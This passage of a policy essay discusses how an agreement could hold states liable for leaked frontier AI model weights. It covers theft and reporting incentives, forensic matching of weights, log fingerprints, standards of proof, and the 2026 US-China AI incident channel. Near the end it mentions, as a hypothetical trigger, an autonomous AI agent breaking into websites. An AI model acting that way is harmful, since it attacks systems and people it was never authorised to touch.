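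Lieber and Press's argument does help narrow the list of possible custodians. Few countries have companies that can train a leading model, so that list would be short even before anyone tested the file.

### Thieves, silence and copies that stay online

The rule would punish a custodian that had guarded its weights well and still had them stolen. It might even encourage theft, since a rival could steal the weights and publish them, and the victim would be penalized.

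The usual reply is to make the duty to prevent leaks a matter of degree. Allison would judge a state less culpable if it had met an agreed "gold standard" of security and let others verify it. Decker suggests that liability should rise with the danger of the material, so that a state would be more liable for losing uranium enriched to 85% than for losing the same amount at 20%. For weights, the duty could rise with the model's measured capability. A state that had met the highest standard would face little penalty after a theft, and a rival would gain little by framing it.

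But a lower penalty for victims of theft also lowers the penalty for a state that orders a release and calls it theft. If the penalty is 100 for a careless state and 20 for a careful one, a careful state can break the agreement and face a penalty of 20, unless somebody proves it ordered the release. Good security partly offsets this problem, because a well-guarded company is hard to steal from. The better a state's security, the less believable its claim of theft, and the more closely others will look at the people who had permission to access the files.

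Punishment also gives states a reason to hide a theft. Decker quotes Michael Levi of the Council on Foreign Relations, who argued that threatening countries such as Russia and Pakistan over lax security would discourage them from telling anyone about a stolen weapon when others might help recover it. Decker also notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency has sometimes learned from the press that a state had seized smuggled nuclear material.

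Suppose a company discovers a theft before the weights appear anywhere, and there is a 30% chance that the thief will publish them. If the state faces a penalty of 100 for an unreported theft once the weights appear, and 40 for a reported theft whether or not they appear, its expected penalty is 30 if it stays silent and 40 if it reports. The penalty for reporting has to be below 30 to make reporting worthwhile, and lower still if the government thinks the thief wants the model for himself. Prompt notice should therefore carry almost no penalty. Decker would also reward and protect individuals who report, including with asylum, which makes keeping quiet riskier.

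The remaining objection is that nothing can undo an upload. Naming Syria in 2016 could have influenced the attacks of 2017 because each attack needed a new order, whereas a model only has to be uploaded once. A penalty could still protect the newer models that soon overtake a leaked one. That would preserve a commercial advantage, but a model that can help somebody make a virus can still do so after a better one comes out. So the agreement has to prevent the first breach, and the parties would need to set the penalties beforehand, as Baliga and colleagues recommend for cyberattacks.

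Prompt notice can still limit the damage. Without the NSA's reported warning to Microsoft, WannaCry would have spread when no patch was available. A government that knew a rival's best hacking model had gotten out could have its own companies use similar models to find and fix flaws in their software. Early warning would help much less against a biological weapon.

### What an investigating body would need

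Somebody would have to establish which model had leaked, whether its owner had met the agreed duties and whether the state was behind the release. The OPCW's IIT is the nearest example of an international body doing such work against a government's wishes.

The OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team (IIT) exists because no single state could veto its mandate. Russia blocked the renewal of the joint UN-OPCW inquiry in the Security Council in 2017, and OPCW members then created the IIT's role by majority vote. Under a treaty between two states, neither can be outvoted, so either could stop an investigation by withholding consent. Decker found the same problem with nuclear material, since the states that own most of it also have vetoes. She proposes that the United States and Russia agree on procedures before any incident and bring in others, perhaps including neutral countries such as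 Norway and Sweden. She also warns, citing the months before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, that setting up a process and then abandoning it can make matters worse.

The IIT could compare samples from attacks with what inspectors knew of Syria's declared stock. Allison wants an international library of nuclear samples for the same purpose, but admits that states have little incentive to contribute evidence that might incriminate them. He argues that a state that refused would make itself a suspect. One analyst cited by Decker thought investigators could trace fissile material to a country with only 60 to 75% likelihood. Tests on weights are much more reliable, and the deposited sample could be harmless. Ten million numbers taken from secret positions in a model with trillions would be more than enough for a correlation test, but could not be used to run the model. A leaker who had shuffled the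 model's internal units could defeat this simple comparison, so the body would sometimes need to examine the full weights under the owner's supervision.

Access is a harder problem. Assad's government kept the IIT out of Syria, but the team could still interview witnesses and study fragments and flight observations. Without the company's logs, leak investigators could identify whose model it was but little more. A company under its government's control might also rewrite the logs before investigators arrived. The company could guard against that suspicion by sending the investigating body a short cryptographic fingerprint of its logs every day, which would reveal nothing about their contents but would expose later changes.

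The parties would also have to agree on a standard of proof. The IIT uses reasonable grounds for every finding, but a single standard would work badly for model weights because the three questions differ in difficulty. Investigators can be close to certain of a file's origin. A finding of negligence could rest on reasonable grounds, but an accusation that a government ordered the release probably needs stronger evidence, since a false one could end the agreement. Decker would likewise reduce penalties as doubt grows about the act, its effects or the intent. She quotes a US National Academies report on who must find the evidence convincing: "Allies and adversaries alike must be persuaded."

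### The channel announced in September

Washington and Beijing have taken a much smaller step. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House announced a "communication channel" for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, as AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports. Washington calls the subject "Super Intelligence", while the Chinese statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) calls it AI. Treaty drafters could tolerate different names, but a limit on publishing weights would need a shared definition of capability, which is much harder to agree on.

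According to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*, neither the US nor China explained what would count as an incident, how the hotline would work or which agency would use it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had proposed the hotline, said in a speech on 10 November that each side would be able to alert the other directly to serious incidents. He also expected the two countries to share good practice on testing models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the hotline or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

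Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi asked for more coordination against AI's safety risks. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) claims that the two agreed on minimum guardrails, but this is weak evidence of a commitment because BigGo Finance is a news aggregator and the article also says they discussed superintelligence without defining it.

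The channel could supply prompt notice, but nothing else that a custodian rule needs. The announcements give nobody a mandate to investigate, access to a company, reference samples or a standard of proof. It also isn't clear that the channel covers leaks. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution divides possible incidents into accidents during research and deliberate attacks that use AI, and stolen weights fit neither category until someone uses them.

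Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on when to tell each other. He thinks an autonomous agent that breaks into websites in either country is a likely trigger. Such rules may fall well short of covering leaks. California's 2025 law on leading AI models requires developers to report the theft of weights only if it results in death or injury.
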